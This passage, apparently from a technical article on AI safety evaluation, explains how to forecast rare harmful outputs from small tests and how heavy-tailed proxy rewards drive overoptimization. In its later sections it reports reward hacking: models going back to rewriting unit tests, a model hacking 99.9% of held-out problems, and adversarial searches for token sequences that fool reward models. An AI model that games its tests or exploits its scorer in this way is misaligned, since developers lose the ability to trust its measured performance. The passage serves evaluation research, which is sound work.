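These bounds apply to the prompts the developer measured. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no severe failures. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% at r = 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million requests. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts tested, so ruling out more than one failure per million takes about 3 million prompts without a failure.

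Estimating the mean takes far less data than estimating the rate of rare failures. If each failure lowers gold reward by 5 units, a failure rate of 0.3% lowers the mean by only 0.015. A developer could know the mean to within a few hundredths and still not know whether the model will fail badly thousands of times a day.

Sampling several responses per prompt can reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, even if the first response was fine.

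### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in deployments larger than the test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows a given unwanted behavior. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular pattern as the number of queries increases.

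The method takes the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the test and converts each one, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The forecast extends this line, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. In an invented example, the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast is about 0.2% for the top 0.01% of queries and 1.7% for the top 0.001%.

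Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

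The baseline for comparison with the tail method fits a normal distribution to all the scores and extrapolates from their mean and spread. The two methods differed most in accuracy when they forecast how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability higher than any in the test. The tail method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the baseline by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. This is good evidence that the mean and spread of ordinary cases are a poor guide to extreme ones, and that the most extreme observed cases are a usable guide.

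Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful output, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method correctly predicted whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three out of four cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate small probabilities directly, using the model's internal activations to steer the search for rare events. Its estimates could be used in the forecasts.

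The method could also apply to overoptimization. Under best-of-n, a prompt whose top-scoring exploit has probability p flips near n = 0.69/p, so the share of prompts that have flipped by n = 1,000 is the share whose exploit probability exceeds about 0.0007. Jones and colleagues forecast this kind of quantity. A developer could estimate the exploit probabilities on a few hundred prompts and forecast how many of a million would flip. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would work less well for reinforcement learning, because training changes the probabilities.

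### Ordinary users and adversaries

Forecasts like the 3,000-per-million limit assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They describe the worst prompt in ordinary use, which depends mainly on how many requests the model receives. A random test sets no limit on the worst prompt an adversary can find, which depends on how well the adversary searches. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt their queries to the model's answers.

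An adversary can keep trying even without a clever search. If each query has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 30,000 queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data, where the total risk could be high even though no single query was likely to succeed.

Searching for failures also has drawbacks as a test, because an optimized search can find failures too rare to matter in practice or miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

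### Rare extreme rewards and the KL penalty

Training against a proxy is also a search, over responses instead of prompts. Developers often restrain it with a penalty on KL divergence, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes when that penalty is enough. The paper models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and the answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while Student's t and the log-normal are heavy-tailed.

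Their main theorem applies when the original model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target and any positive divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target in mean proxy reward while staying below that divergence from the original model. The proof constructs a policy that answers as the original model does, except that it raises the probability of a reward above some high threshold t to about c/t. These rare responses raise the mean by about c or more and add a divergence of roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is their original probability. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. With a normal distribution, log(1/P(t)) grows as t²/2, so the added divergence increases.

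The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the mean reward by 1 in this way, for a standard normal distribution and for a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Reward threshold | Normal (nats) | Student t (nats) | Share of responses above the threshold after optimization, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.21 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.051 | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.008 | 0.067% |

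The smallest KL divergence that raises the mean of the normal distribution by 1 is 0.5 nats, which comes from shifting all of it slightly. With the heavy tail, the policies with the least divergence leave almost every answer unchanged and write an extreme one very rarely, about once in 1,500 answers in the last row. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The mean gold reward would then stay near its starting value while the mean proxy reward rose without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. An average gold curve would show only a lack of improvement.

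If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for a cruder optimizer that accepts any response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, so heavy tails can also be dangerous without a KL penalty.

The theorem shows that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues argue that it might when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value. They consider a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how severe each hack is. Once the mean proxy reward is large, making the hacks more severe while letting answer quality fall yields more proxy reward than hacking less often. This is an informal argument about a toy model, and they did not test it in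 training.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards from two open reward models have heavy tails. One model has 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model with Starling. They then compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how heavy its tail is. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle on a stable value.

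The small model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama answers, where the Hill estimate never stabilized. One outlier made Starling's rewards for random tokens ambiguous, but they were still consistent with a light tail.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the Llama model had a probability of about e^(−1340) of writing it. A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. With a normal tail, the same divergence would allow a much larger gain.

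Kwa and colleagues conclude that current reward models appear light-tailed, but their evidence covers only two models. A sample of 16,000 answers can miss anything rarer than about one in 5,000, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

Independent, light-tailed errors can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think errors depend on quality instead, so answers with large errors tend to be bad. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

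Light tails also don't prevent flips on individual prompts. Switching to an exploit that originally had a probability of one in 1,000 takes at most 6.9 nats of KL divergence on that prompt, however the rewards are distributed. Scores from rubrics or unit tests have a fixed maximum, so they can't be heavy-tailed, but a model that Wu and Tang trained on unit tests ended up hacking 99.9% of held-out problems.

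### Later tests of the light-tail finding

Newer reward models have also looked light-tailed in ordinary use. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined rewards for a small model's answers to competition maths questions. Nine distributions had irregular bodies, some with several peaks, but the top 20% of each closely matched the tail of a normal distribution. This supports the finding of Kwa and colleagues, but only within the range of rewards sampled.

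The scorer there was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the same model in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a language model to produce sequences of token numbers that the reward model scored highly, whether or not the sequences made sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores kept rising and became heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed in ordinary use and still have a heavy tail that an optimizer can find.

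Zhang and colleagues also made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty and scored its answers to 128 held-out prompts with a stronger "gold" reward model. The mean gold reward rose and then collapsed with the heavy-tailed rewards, but they saw no collapse with the original ones.

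However, the transformation changes the scale of the rewards as well as the tail. A reward of 2 becomes 256 at the eighth power, but the penalty keeps the same weight, so it restrains high-scoring answers much less. This may explain part of the collapse. Best-of-n selects by ranking, so it would pick the same answers with any of these powers.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. KL is the average of the log probability ratios, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, so a rare answer with an enormous ratio raises it much more. The policy in the last row of the table has a KL divergence of 0.008 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 6 nats. In both experiments, the gold reward levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of falling. But the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL at these orders, and every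 penalty had the same weight in the power experiment, so the models may have been safer partly because they changed less.

The shape of the proxy's tail differs between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models it with a separate parameter for each prompt. But the tail of the scores alone may not be enough to predict failure. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if the correct answers have the heavier tail. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting n would help, the spread of the highest scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing. The measured quality of the highest-scoring answers had a ROC-AUC of 0.983.

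### How far to trust the trend

Reward models' average accuracy at ranking pairs of answers predicted those failures almost as well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.972. The limit on n helped reliably in only nine of 130 cases, too few to separate the two predictors, but the result favours averages. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) reported less reassuring results in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the result of optimizing against it was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Among proxies of similar accuracy, some led to almost no fall in gold reward, while others led to a clear fall.

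Average curves have been better at predicting how they themselves continue, as the best-of-n formula did up to n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues also found that models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, so a developer might hope to measure the peak on a small model and apply the result to a larger one. Jones and colleagues had some success extrapolating the extremes themselves, across up to three orders of magnitude.

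But an average can extrapolate well for the wrong reasons, or for only some of the cases. In the robot experiment, the pooled results showed no overoptimization although flawed scorers had removed most of the safety benefit. Gao and colleagues also warned that the scaling laws themselves might break down once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which they call "adversarial" Goodhart. The errors in their experiments were of other kinds, because their models were too weak for this. They thought such manipulation might come with phase changes, which are abrupt shifts that break the trend. Their gold reward was also a model, so their curves don't measure any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

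Models now manipulate proxies in practice. In the runs Wu and Tang described, models went back to rewriting tests after a phase of mostly honest attempts. A developer extrapolating from that phase would not have predicted this.

Best-of-n could go wrong in a similar way. If a weak model writes a certain exploit once in 10 million answers, the exploit appears on only about 0.6% of prompts even at n = 60,000, too few to noticeably change the average curve. A more capable model that can work out how the scorer works might write the same exploit once in 1,000 answers, and best-of-n would then select it on most prompts by n = 700.
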